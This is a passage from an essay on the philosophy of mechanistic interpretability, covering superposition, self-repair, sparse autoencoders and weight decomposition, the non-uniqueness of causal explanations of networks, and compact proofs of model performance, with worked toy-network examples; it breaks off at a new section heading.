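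The analogy is poorly chosen, because biochemists in the 1950s traced the disease to a single changed amino acid in haemoglobin. But her general point holds, since causes at one level need not be units at the level below. The point is more useful for defending everyday talk about beliefs than for explaining a network. To test whether a stored fact caused an answer, a researcher must know which change to the network would remove that fact and leave most others intact.

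The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions another reply, that networks in which activation flows only forward are too weak to model short-term memory. This is relevant to whether human beings have beliefs, but not to whether that network, or a larger one, has separable parts.

### More features than dimensions

Van Gelder used "superposition" for any case in which the same resources represent several items. AI researchers usually use the term more narrowly, for a network that represents more features than it has dimensions (independent activations). Williams and colleagues describe the hypothesis that these features are directions in activation space almost at right angles to one another.

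The simplest case has three features and two units. Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles, so we place the three features 120 degrees apart:

d1 = (1, 0)

d2 = (−0.5, 0.866)

d3 = (−0.5, −0.866)

The network represents active features by adding their directions. It reads a feature by multiplying each activation by the corresponding number in that feature's direction, adding the products and applying ReLU. If only the first feature is active, the activations are (1, 0) and the sums for the three features are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, so the network reads the first feature at full strength and the other two as absent.

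If the first and second features are both active, the activations are (0.5, 0.866). The sums are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each active feature is detected at half strength. If all three features are active, their directions cancel and all three sums are 0.

This arrangement works well if features are rarely active together. If each of the three features is active independently on 1% of inputs, two or more are active together on only about 0.03% of inputs, so the network can represent all three with two units and almost no error. If each is active on half of inputs, two or more are active together half the time, and the readings are often wrong.

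Superposition also complicates experiments. When the first two features are active, removing the second raises the reading of the first from 0.5 to 1. An intervention meant for one feature thus changes another, and any effect on the output may come through either. This violates Woodward's condition that an intervention must act only through the variable under study. Each feature has its own direction, but their effects are not fully separate.

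### Parts with substitutes

Even when researchers can isolate a part, removing it may not reveal what it does. Suppose two units a and b are each either 0 or 1, and the output is

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)

When units a and b are both 1, the output is 1 − ReLU(−1) = 1. If we set either one to 0, the output is 1 − ReLU(0), which is still 1. If we set both to 0, the output is 1 − ReLU(1) = 0. A researcher who set only one unit to 0 at a time would conclude that neither affects the output.

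Philosophers call this overdetermination. If two stones hit a window together and either alone would have broken it, the window would still have broken if only one stone had hit it. On the simple view that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither stone was a cause. An interventionist can avoid this result by holding one factor fixed. With b held at 0, changing a from 0 to 1 changes the output from 0 to 1, so a is a cause.

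A different arrangement produces the same experimental result. Let the input x be 1, and let a = x, b = ReLU(x − a) and y = a + b. Normally a is 1, b is 0 and y is 1. If we set a to 0, b rises to 1 and y stays at 1. Here b is a backup that is inactive until a fails, which philosophers call pre-emption. Ramsey and colleagues describe a human case, in which Alice goes to her office because she wants to talk to her research assistant. She also wants to send some e-mails. That desire plays no part in her decision, but it might have taken her there if she had not wanted to talk to her assistant.

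They thought a distributed network could not have this structure. But in the small network, we can tell which unit produced the answer. We record that b was 0 in the normal run, hold it at 0, and remove a. The output falls to 0, so a produced the original answer.

Language models compensate for missing parts. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind removed attention layers, which move information between tokens, and found that a later layer often made up for part of the loss. They named this the Hydra effect. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda reported similar compensation in several families of models after removing a single attention head, which is one component of an attention layer. The compensation was usually incomplete, varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. Some of it came from the step that rescales a model's activations before the output,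 which could restore up to 30% of a head's direct effect. This rescaling is not a backup dedicated to the missing head, so even if removing a head has little effect, the network may not have a second part that does the same job.

Researchers can get around self-repair by holding later parts at their recorded values or by removing several parts at once. The number of tests for the second method grows quickly. A thousand parts form 499,500 pairs, and when any one of three parts can perform a function, researchers have to test triples.

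### Separating features in activations

If superposed features are directions, a method that finds those directions might recover the hidden parts that Ramsey and colleagues could not rule out. Sparse autoencoders, which learn large dictionaries of directions, are the best-known attempt. Their record on practical tasks is mixed, but we can also judge them by how much of a network they account for.

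In the example with three features, the activations (0.5, 0.866) equal d1 + d2, so a method that finds the smallest set of directions that add up to the activations would recover both features at full strength. A sparse autoencoder usually estimates all the strengths in one step, much as the network reads them. If it used the half-strength readings, it would reconstruct (0.25, 0.433), which is only half of the activations.

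Real sparse autoencoders also leave a remainder. In 2024, OpenAI trained one with 16 million directions on the activations of GPT-4. When its reconstruction replaced the original activations, the model predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. The directions therefore capture much of what the model uses, but the remainder also contains information that later layers use.

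The dictionary may not be necessary for finding sparse parts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a 2026 conference paper by Arora, Wu and colleagues, reports that the units in a language model's multilayer perceptrons, the parts that process each token separately, are as sparse a set of features as those of sparse autoencoders. Arora, Wu and colleagues used these units to trace circuits with causal effects. If this holds widely, distributed representation is less of an obstacle to finding parts than researchers had assumed. But sparsity alone does not give each unit one meaning, because a unit in a small circuit can still serve several purposes.

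Another 2026 paper, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, raises a more serious problem. Lindsey and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders as replacement models in their work on Claude. The paper tests the method on a small logical network whose true circuit is known. The transcoder sometimes replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps, which reproduced the network's behaviour but not its mechanism.

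For the Dallas prompt, this error would turn "Dallas leads to Texas, and Texas leads to Austin" into "Dallas leads to Austin". The error removes intermediate steps, so it gives no reason to doubt that Claude represented Texas. The answer "Sacramento" also came from an intervention on Claude itself. But the graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, and the method could have produced at least part of it.

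Ramsey and colleagues would have a further objection to all of these methods. They rejected the proposal that stored beliefs are patterns of activation because activations last only while the network processes an input, whereas a person goes on believing that kangaroos are marsupials while thinking about something else. A separable activation can cause one answer, but separable knowledge would have to be in the weights.

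### Taking the weights apart

Researchers have tried to divide the weights in the way that (2, −1) divides into (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −1.5). In 2025, a group at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a method called attribution-based parameter decomposition. It looks for simple pieces that add up to the original weights, with the network needing as few of them as possible for any one input. In the small example, the network needs only the first piece for (1, 1) and only the second for (1, −1).

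Decomposing the weights answers Ramsey and colleagues more directly than a sparse autoencoder does, because a piece of the weights persists when the network is idle and can contribute to one answer but not another. A successful decomposition also assigns every part of the weights to a piece. The pieces could still be hard to interpret, and the second and third requirements can conflict. A single piece containing all the weights would meet the second, since no input would need more than one piece, but it would fail the third because it would not be simple.

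The group tested the method on small networks whose correct division they knew, including one that superposes five features in two dimensions, and recovered the expected pieces. This shows that distributed storage can be separable in principle. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) decomposes weights to search for circuits in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In a large model, nobody knows the correct division in advance, so researchers have to judge the pieces by their effects.

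### Networks with few connections

Engineers can train a network to be less tangled from the start, instead of untangling an ordinary one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this by setting all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many units.

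They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible completions. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well. To exclude a unit from the circuit, they froze it at its average activation, so it no longer carried information about the input.

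At the same level of task performance, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on its task. This second test is important because it can detect redundant units that a search for the smallest circuit leaves out. In the network with y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), such a search would keep only one of the two units, but removing that unit would change nothing, which would show that the circuit was incomplete.

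The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One unit detects a quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head later finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

A second circuit detects whether a list of numbers is inside another list, which affects how many brackets are needed to close it. The model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and compares the result with a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that this method should fail on long lists, a failure they had not used to find the circuit. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket over 10. The model did make this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

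Making a model of fixed size sparser, by setting more of its weights to zero, makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They call sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They studied only three circuits in detail, chosen because the circuits looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

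Sparse models show that a network can learn these tasks with separable parts, but not that ordinary networks have such parts. To connect the two kinds of network, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an existing ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's at every layer. They describe the results as preliminary.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) compares sparse models with ordinary ones, including Pythia-70m, a small language model. It concludes that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models have a describable role, far more than in the ordinary ones. Ramsey and colleagues thought interpretation would fail for single weights, so their argument applies much less to networks trained to be sparse.

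*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicates the main results of Gao and colleagues but presents evidence that the circuits do not match the computation in the full model. The search rewards a circuit for performing the task when everything else is frozen, so the selected units may solve the task in a way the full model does not. The test for redundancy would miss this problem if the full model needs the same units for a different method, because removing them could still damage its performance. The prediction about long lists is better evidence for that circuit because it concerns how the full model behaves.

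### How nearly decomposable a network is

William Bechtel and Robert Richardson argued in *Discovering Complexity* (1993) that scientists who look for mechanisms by dividing a system into parts assume that the system is nearly decomposable. The concept comes from the economist Herbert Simon. A system is nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them, so that a scientist can study each part almost in isolation. In a house with well-insulated rooms, for example, we can predict a room's temperature over the next few minutes without knowing the temperature next door. Bechtel and Richardson thought the assumption might fail for distributed networks.

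The circuit for closing strings meets the condition only while the model is closing strings. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The circuit performs the task nearly as well when almost everything else is frozen, so little of the activity elsewhere affects it. But the other 32 connections may matter in other tasks, where the same components may belong to different circuits. The model is therefore nearly decomposable for this task, without having a fixed set of parts that would explain everything it does.

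The evidence for ordinary language models is weaker. "The Hydra Effect" found that removing one layer usually affects only a few later layers, which suggests that layers are loosely coupled. Researchers can also sometimes change one represented item and predict the new answer, as when they swapped "Texas" for "California" in Claude. This refutes the claim that it never makes sense to single out one representation in a distributed network as a cause. However, sparse autoencoders fail to capture enough of a model's activity that omitting the remainder badly impairs its predictions, and self-repair makes the effect of one part depend on others.

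The remainder might consist of many rarer features that a larger dictionary would find, or of interactions that no set of separate directions can capture. Larger dictionaries and better training should keep reducing it if it consists of rarer features, but if it consists of interactions, the improvement should stop well before the model's original performance returns. Near decomposability is well supported for some tasks in small networks and for some behaviours of large ones, but until researchers can tell which explanation is right, it remains an assumption about a large network as a whole.

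## Whether one network admits several equally good explanations

Even if a network has separable parts, there may be more than one good way to divide it. The small exclusive-or network, with h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and y = h1 − 2·h2, has at least two descriptions.

On the count reading, h1 counts the ones in the input, h2 is AND (1 only if both inputs are 1), and the output is the count minus twice AND. On the OR reading, the important quantities are h1 − h2, which is OR (1 if at least one input is 1), and h2, which is AND. The output is OR minus AND.

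| Input | Count (h1) | OR (h1 − h2) | AND (h2) | Count − 2·AND | OR − AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both readings pass their own intervention tests. To test the count reading, we set h1 or h2 to its value from another input. To test the OR reading, we change either OR or AND, keep the other fixed, and set h1 and h2 to the values that give that combination. The output always matches the prediction from each reading, because h1 − 2·h2 and (h1 − h2) − h2 are equal.

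But suppose we switch AND on for the input (1, 0). On the count reading, the count stays at 1 and h2 becomes 1, so the output is 1 − 2·1 = −1. On the OR reading, OR stays at 1, so when h2 becomes 1, h1 has to rise to 2, and the output is 1 − 1 = 0. The effect of AND depends on what we hold fixed. Similarly, if we add a woman to a committee and keep its size fixed, a man has to leave, but if we keep the number of men fixed, the committee grows.

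The two readings still predict the same result for every change to the units themselves. For example, setting both h1 and h2 to 1 means OR = 0 and AND = 1 under the OR reading, and both readings predict −1. They differ only in which quantities they treat as the network's parts.

### Counting the explanations of small networks

An explanation is identifiable if the accepted tests rule out all its rivals. To check whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations. In one strategy, they searched for circuits that reproduce the network's output on their own, and then for ways to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate. In the other, they started with an algorithm and searched for places in the network where interventions had the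 effects expected from the algorithm.

One network with two hidden layers of three units each computed exclusive or. It contained 85 circuits that did this perfectly, and each circuit had an average of 535.8 interpretations. For the second strategy, Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms, but both fitted, with 159 mappings in total.

Increasing the size of the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of interpretations from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation. The true numbers of interpretations are higher, because the search for circuits skipped the denser ones. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding more gates beyond four did not noticeably reduce it further. In a larger network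 that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

The tests did exclude many candidates. For another exclusive-or network, the researchers listed 56 formulas, of which only four had a valid mapping. Many of the surviving interpretations also differ only in states that never occur. In one fully described circuit, two units feed the output unit. Under eight of its 24 interpretations, the first unit is on exactly when the second is off, and the output is on when the second is on. The output unit could compute "the second is on", "the first is off", "the second is on and the first is off" or "if the first is on, so is the second". Each of these four gates appears in two of the eight interpretations. The gates disagree only when both units are on or both are off, which no input produces. A researcher could force those states to see which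 gate is right.

Interventions on one variable at a time do not remove all the ambiguity, since the 159 mappings passed them. The full definition of causal abstraction also requires interventions on several variables together, which might exclude some of the mappings. Méloux and colleagues recommend stricter tests of this kind to anyone who needs a unique explanation, but they leave open whether a unique explanation is necessary.

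### Several circuits in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers have found alternatives there too. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used questions with a hidden intermediate step, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through its main character, Simba, to the answer "Scar". When he copied in the activations of 12 units from a run on a question whose answer was "Simba", the model's preference usually switched from "Scar" to "Simba". He tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 units. In three small models, the smallest subsets that switched this answer had four, seven and eight units. Across all the questions and models, the full group switched the answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no units in common could each switch it alone.

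A single description covers both subsets, because the units' effects roughly added up. Each unit pushes the model towards "Simba", and any subset that pushes hard enough changes the answer. The experiment therefore does not yet give us two rival explanations, but it is a better objection to calling one subset "the circuit".

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues that such alternatives are bound to exist. If the effect of a set of connections is roughly the sum of their individual contributions, different sets can have nearly the same total. For example, 20 connections form 1,048,576 subsets. If all the totals lie between 0 and 100, and we divide this range into 1,000 equal intervals, at least one interval contains the totals of 1,049 or more subsets. These totals differ by at most 0.1, so the subsets give the same answer if a difference that small cannot change it. The paper proves, under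 its assumption of local linearity, that some equally accurate circuits also have few connections in common.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) likewise reports circuits with different structures but identical functions in language models with up to 1.4 billion weights. A long list of circuits may therefore overstate how many different explanations there are.

### A theorem that makes causal abstraction trivial

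A more general problem arises when researchers may use any mapping they like between a network and an algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that a network then matches every algorithm for its task, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
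3. Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough, and has its layers in a suitable order, to accommodate the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

We can see roughly why the theorem holds by building such a mapping. Each input produces different activations, so the mapping can identify the input from them and assign the algorithm's variables the values they would have for it. If we then change one variable, some state of the layer produces the output the algorithm would now give, and the mapping can translate the changed variables into that state. The network then appears to follow the algorithm, even though the mapping does most of the computation.

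The small exclusive-or network does not meet the second assumption, because the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give h1 = 1 and h2 = 0. No mapping from the hidden units can recover x1, so an algorithm that stores x1 in the hidden layer does not fit the network. Sutter and colleagues prove that the assumption almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding.

An experiment also tested whether a computer could find such mappings. Language models from the openly available Pythia family had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm first determines the order in which the two names recur and then picks the recipient's name. With a complicated mapping, itself a small neural network, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models of every size. It also largely matched the two smallest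 models after training, although they never learned the task. These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

The search sometimes failed. In a simpler network that compared pairs of inputs, it found no mapping under which an algorithm that copies the first input matched the network much more than half the time. The theorem guarantees that a mapping exists, but not that a search will find it. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their mapping network was too small.

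### Putnam's argument about rocks

Hilary Putnam raised an earlier version of this problem in *Representation and Reality* (1988). He argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a fixed number of states. Suppose an automaton goes through the states A, B, A, B, and a rock is in a slightly different physical state at each of four moments. If we define A as "the rock's state at moment 1 or 3" and B as "its state at moment 2 or 4", the rock goes through the same sequence. Putnam used this argument against the view that to have a mind is to implement the right computation.

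The usual reply is that the rock matches only the sequence that actually occurred, whereas a computer implementing an automaton would also have gone to the right state if its input or present state had been different. This reply does not work against Sutter and colleagues' theorem, because their mappings cover every input and the interventions.

David Chalmers noticed in 1996 that even requirements about what a system would have done in other circumstances are too easy to satisfy if an automaton's states have no internal structure. A device with a clock, a dial and a memory of its inputs could meet them. He therefore required each part of the abstract state to correspond to a separate part of the physical system. In a network, each variable would need its own set of units. This restriction excludes the mappings in the theorem, but also distributed representations in which several variables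 share units, so researchers who study such representations need a weaker one.

### Restricting the mappings

Researchers usually allow only linear mappings, in which each variable depends on weighted sums of activations. The theorem does not apply to linear mappings. One reason to prefer them is that units in the next layer also compute weighted sums, so those units can use a linear quantity directly. If a researcher needs eight extra layers to extract a quantity, the network itself may be unable to use it.

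The experiments give this restriction some support. In the 410-million-weight Pythia model, the match under a linear mapping improved as the model learned the task, whereas an eight-layer mapping matched almost perfectly throughout, even before training. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but cannot formally justify the restriction. They cite evidence that networks represent some concepts nonlinearly. Their linear mappings were also sometimes more accurate than the network, so even a linear mapping may partly learn the task.

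Linearity also does not help us choose between the count reading and the OR reading, since h1 − h2 is a weighted sum. A restriction to single units would favour the count reading, but we would need a reason to think that single units matter more than their differences. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) states that, in general, a restriction makes a property of a representation identifiable only if it excludes every alternative that gives the same predictions but lacks the property. Without independent evidence for the restriction, we are therefore only assuming that the explanation is unique.

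### Testing explanations on new cases

A mapping that has only memorised its examples should fail on new ones. Sutter and colleagues tested their mapping on sentences with names that were not in its training data, and the match was poor. An algorithm that tracks the order of names should work for any names, so this mapping had not captured a general procedure. Researchers can use this test to reject a particular mapping, but the theorem still implies that some mapping would work for all the names.

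Researchers can also repeat an analysis on an untrained network, whose weights are random. If the method finds an algorithm there equally well, its success on the trained network is not evidence of what that network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this control. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using standard statistics, detected apparent responses in its brain.

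Different interventions can separate explanations that agree on one test. In another experiment, Yavuz found 12 units whose removal weakened a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%. The units could have held the answer or supplied a signal that the model needed for all the questions. Replacing their activations with those from questions about other countries changed almost nothing, which showed that they supplied a nearly constant signal.

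No such test can separate the count reading from the OR reading, because their equations are equivalent for all values of h1 and h2.

### Choosing by explanatory virtues

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by their explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. *Evaluating Explanations* proposes doing the same for explanations of networks. It begins with a dispute in which two groups studied the same model and proposed contradictory mechanisms that both seemed valid. The most important virtues for such choices, according to the paper, are simplicity, fruitfulness (success on data that were not available when someone devised the explanation) and being hard to vary.

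An explanation is hard to vary if small changes would make it fit the data worse or make it more complicated. The paper defines an explanation's score as the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the data, minus its complexity, so an explanation is hard to vary if no small change raises its score. An unrestricted mapping is easy to vary because a researcher can adjust it to fit almost any result.

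We could use the same score to decide whether a more complicated mapping is worthwhile. Suppose that a simple mapping gives each of 100 observed results a probability of 0.9, and a complicated one gives each 0.99. The complicated mapping fits the results about 14 bits better, so it scores higher only if its description is less than about 14 bits longer. With a million results, the gain in fit would be about 137,500 bits. The score gives one answer to Sutter and colleagues' complaint that nobody has a principled way to balance accuracy against complexity, but the length of a description depends on the language we write it in.

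Each reading of the small network is simpler in one respect. The OR reading has the simpler algorithm, because its variables are always 0 or 1 and it needs no factor of 2, while the count reading has the simpler mapping, because each variable is a single unit. Méloux and colleagues also found that choosing by simplicity still left more than one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected just because it uses one more unit than a completely different one.

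Simplicity cannot break every tie. In the earlier network with output 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), if a and b both copy the same input, either unit alone gives the correct output. There are then two smallest circuits, one with a and one with b. They are exactly alike, so no measure of simplicity can favour one. The best explanation here is that either a or b is enough.

### Accepting several explanations

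Williams and colleagues question whether a network has one true decomposition. When a larger dictionary of directions splits one feature into several narrower ones, the broad and narrow features may describe mechanisms at different levels, with neither more real than the other. Researchers often take the split instead as a sign that they have not yet found the correct features.

The count and OR readings are compatible in a similar way, because subtracting AND from the count gives OR. Méloux and colleagues mention a comparable case in physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. But if two mechanisms predict different results for the same change to the units, at least one must be wrong.

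*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests that researchers state which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure error. Once they have fixed these three things, the network determines which explanations fit best. If several fit equally well, the researchers should report all of them.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) tests whether two networks share an interpretation without first finding it. It treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Whether the count and OR readings are equivalent then depends on which mappings we allow. If each variable must map to a single unit, our small network implements only the count reading, and a network with separate units for OR and AND implements only the OR reading.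 If we also allow sums and differences of units, each reading fits both networks, provided the output is a plain weighted sum. If we allowed every mapping, nearly all interpretations of a task would be equivalent, by Sutter and colleagues' theorem.

The method creates variants of each of two networks by changing components that don't affect the behaviour under study. It then checks whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. If they are not, the two networks probably share an interpretation.

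Sun and Toneva tested this on 600 networks that determine whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built the networks from six known procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting. The average agreement score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.43 among the sorting procedures but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. On a task like the one about the mango, the average scores within two families of language models were 0.73 and 0.92, compared with 0.13 between the families. This matches earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. With this method, researchers could study a small model in place of a large one, but they would still need to know which components do not matter, and the method does not determine which description of a shared procedure to use.

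### What non-uniqueness means for each account

If several explanations are equally good, mechanists have to give up the most, because they often claim to have found *the* mechanism. An intervention that fits one algorithm does not support this claim until researchers have ruled out the plausible rivals. Many causal claims would still hold, however. When researchers replaced Claude's "Texas" features with "California" ones, it answered "Sacramento", and this remains true even if another description divides the computation differently. A mechanist can still claim that these features affected the answer without claiming that they are the only correct way to divide the computation.

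A pragmatist has less trouble, because the purpose of an explanation can determine which description to use. Someone who can change only one unit at a time will prefer the count reading, while someone who thinks in logical terms may prefer the OR reading. But pragmatists still have a problem when two explanations fit all the tested cases and support different actions in a new one. They can't choose between the two by past usefulness, so they need a further test as much as a mechanist does.

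Having several equally good explanations doesn't affect what we can deduce from the weights. The input (1, 1) and the three equations imply that the output is 0, whether we call h1 a count or the sum of OR and AND. The deduction starts from the saved weights, so it also doesn't require the training examples to determine them. But a positivist who wants laws about what the network represents has to choose how to map activations to meanings, just as the mechanist does.

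## Whether a derivation from the weights can be short enough to explain

Deduction avoids the choice between rival descriptions, but it can be far too long for anyone to follow. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, needs roughly one multiplication per weight for each token it processes. A person doing one multiplication per second would need more than 2,200 years to derive a single token. According to the indefeasibility thesis, this derivation would still be an explanation. But it may be longer than necessary, because it treats every weight separately and doesn't use patterns among them.

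### Checking every input or using a pattern

We can extend the exclusive-or network to ten inputs, each either 0 or 1. If s is the number of ones, the network is

h1 = ReLU(s)

h2 = ReLU(s − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

We count the network's output, y, as "yes" if it is above 0.5. The output should be "yes" when exactly one input is 1, and we want to prove that it is always correct.

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 1,024 possible inputs. A shorter proof uses the fact that all 20 weights from the inputs to the hidden units equal 1. The output therefore depends only on s, the number of ones in the input, which leaves 11 cases. When s is at least 1, y = s − 2(s − 1) = 2 − s, so y is never above 0 when s is 2 or more. This reduces the 11 cases to three: no ones, a single one, and more than one. With 100 inputs, brute force would be infeasible. The short proof would still have three cases,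 but it would require checking that 200 weights equal 1.

Training rarely produces such exact weights. Suppose each of the 20 weights is within 0.02 of 1. A simple proof allows for ten errors of 0.02 in each hidden unit, or 0.2 in total, so the error in y could be as large as 0.2 + 2·0.2 = 0.6. An error of that size cannot change the answer when s is 3 or more, because y should then be −1 or lower. But it could change the answer for the 56 inputs with fewer ones, so the proof guarantees only 968 correct answers out of 1,024, or 94.5%.

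A better proof uses the fact that an input of 0 contributes no error, whatever its weight. The error in y is then at most 0.06·s, which is 0.12 when s is 2, and the proof guarantees 100%. The simple proof gave a lower figure for the same network because it left out this fact about how the network works.

### Proofs about small transformers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, constructed such proofs for trained networks. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one attention head and no multilayer perceptron. On average, the transformers answer correctly for 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible sequences.

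In all the transformers, the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to into the output. Attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time a number increases by 1, so 12 gets about 12 times as much attention as 10.

Each proof consists of a general argument and the record of a computation. People write the argument, which shows that a certain program never overstates the accuracy of any network of this type. A computer then runs the program on the weights of one network and produces the record. The proof has the form of the repaired positivist deduction, with a general premise and the weights as particular conditions. Because the record is much longer than the argument, Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in it.

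| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only simplified sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention depends on size | 2 million | 70.2% |

The simplified sequences contain at most three different numbers. Because the head takes a weighted average of what it copies, a transformer that is right on all the relevant simplified sequences must also be right on the sequences that mix them, so the program has to consider combinations of three numbers instead of four. The shortest proof in the table also groups all numbers well below the maximum, since they get little attention, and assumes the worst case for the whole group.

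Such assumptions shorten a proof but loosen its guarantee. For example, y and 10 − y always add up to 10, but if y can be anything from 0 to 10, a program that takes the worst case of each quantity separately would use 0 for both and get a sum of 0. Gross and colleagues reduced this loss by moving the part that depends on the shared number from one quantity to the other. Without this technique, the guarantee in the last row falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

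Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that strategies using more of the mechanism tended to produce shorter proofs. Proofs of the same length gave higher guarantees for transformers that matched the description more closely. In the AXRP interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross describes interpretability as compressing explanations of large models, and proofs as a way to measure how much compression researchers achieve. The transformers' task is very simple, however, and Gross and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the transformers.

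### Proofs for other networks

Multilayer perceptrons are harder to compress than attention because they apply a nonlinear function to sums of many inputs. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a perceptron in a transformer that adds numbers on a 59-hour clock, so that 40 + 30 = 11. Earlier researchers knew what this perceptron computed, but could confirm it only by trying every input. Yip and colleagues found that its 512 units approximate an integral, where each unit contributes the area of one rectangle under a curve. They could then use calculus to bound the error, in a number of steps proportional to the number of weights.

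A proof can also show that an explanation is incomplete. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects. Other researchers had proposed two explanations of such networks, but Wu and colleagues could not derive a useful guarantee from either. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time brute force takes. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, and inspection showed that many of these worked differently.

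Intervention tests had not exposed the gap. Wu and colleagues repeated an earlier group's interventions on a network that could not have worked as that group proposed, and the results still pointed in the same direction. A tight guarantee is therefore stronger evidence for an explanation than those interventions were, but a failed proof counts less against one, because the researchers' assumptions may have been too pessimistic.

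People had to devise all these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to derive them from a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but describes the activations of many layers with one set of features. The proof treats each feature separately and adds an error term for the interactions between features. On a small language model that writes simple stories, the method gave an informative bound within a single perceptron layer, but not for the whole model. Penalising interactions during the crosscoder's training helped by raising the strongest feature's average share of the total input to a unit from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss in how well the crosscoder reconstructed the activations.

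### Errors that compound

Interactions matter because a proof has to allow for the worst way errors could combine. Suppose 100 errors are each either +0.01 or −0.01. If their signs are independent, their sum is typically about 0.1 in size, but a proof must allow for a sum of 1 unless it can show that the signs do not all agree. The problem grows with depth. If each layer could at worst double the error it receives, an error of 0.01 could grow to 10.24 after ten layers.

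Gross and colleagues met this problem even in a transformer with one layer. The part that determines attention is a product of several matrices, and a simple approximation of the whole product has a small error. When they approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They could avoid this only by multiplying the matrices out, which lengthens the proof. They suspect that in many networks there is no short, understandable explanation of why small errors don't build up.

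### Presuming independence

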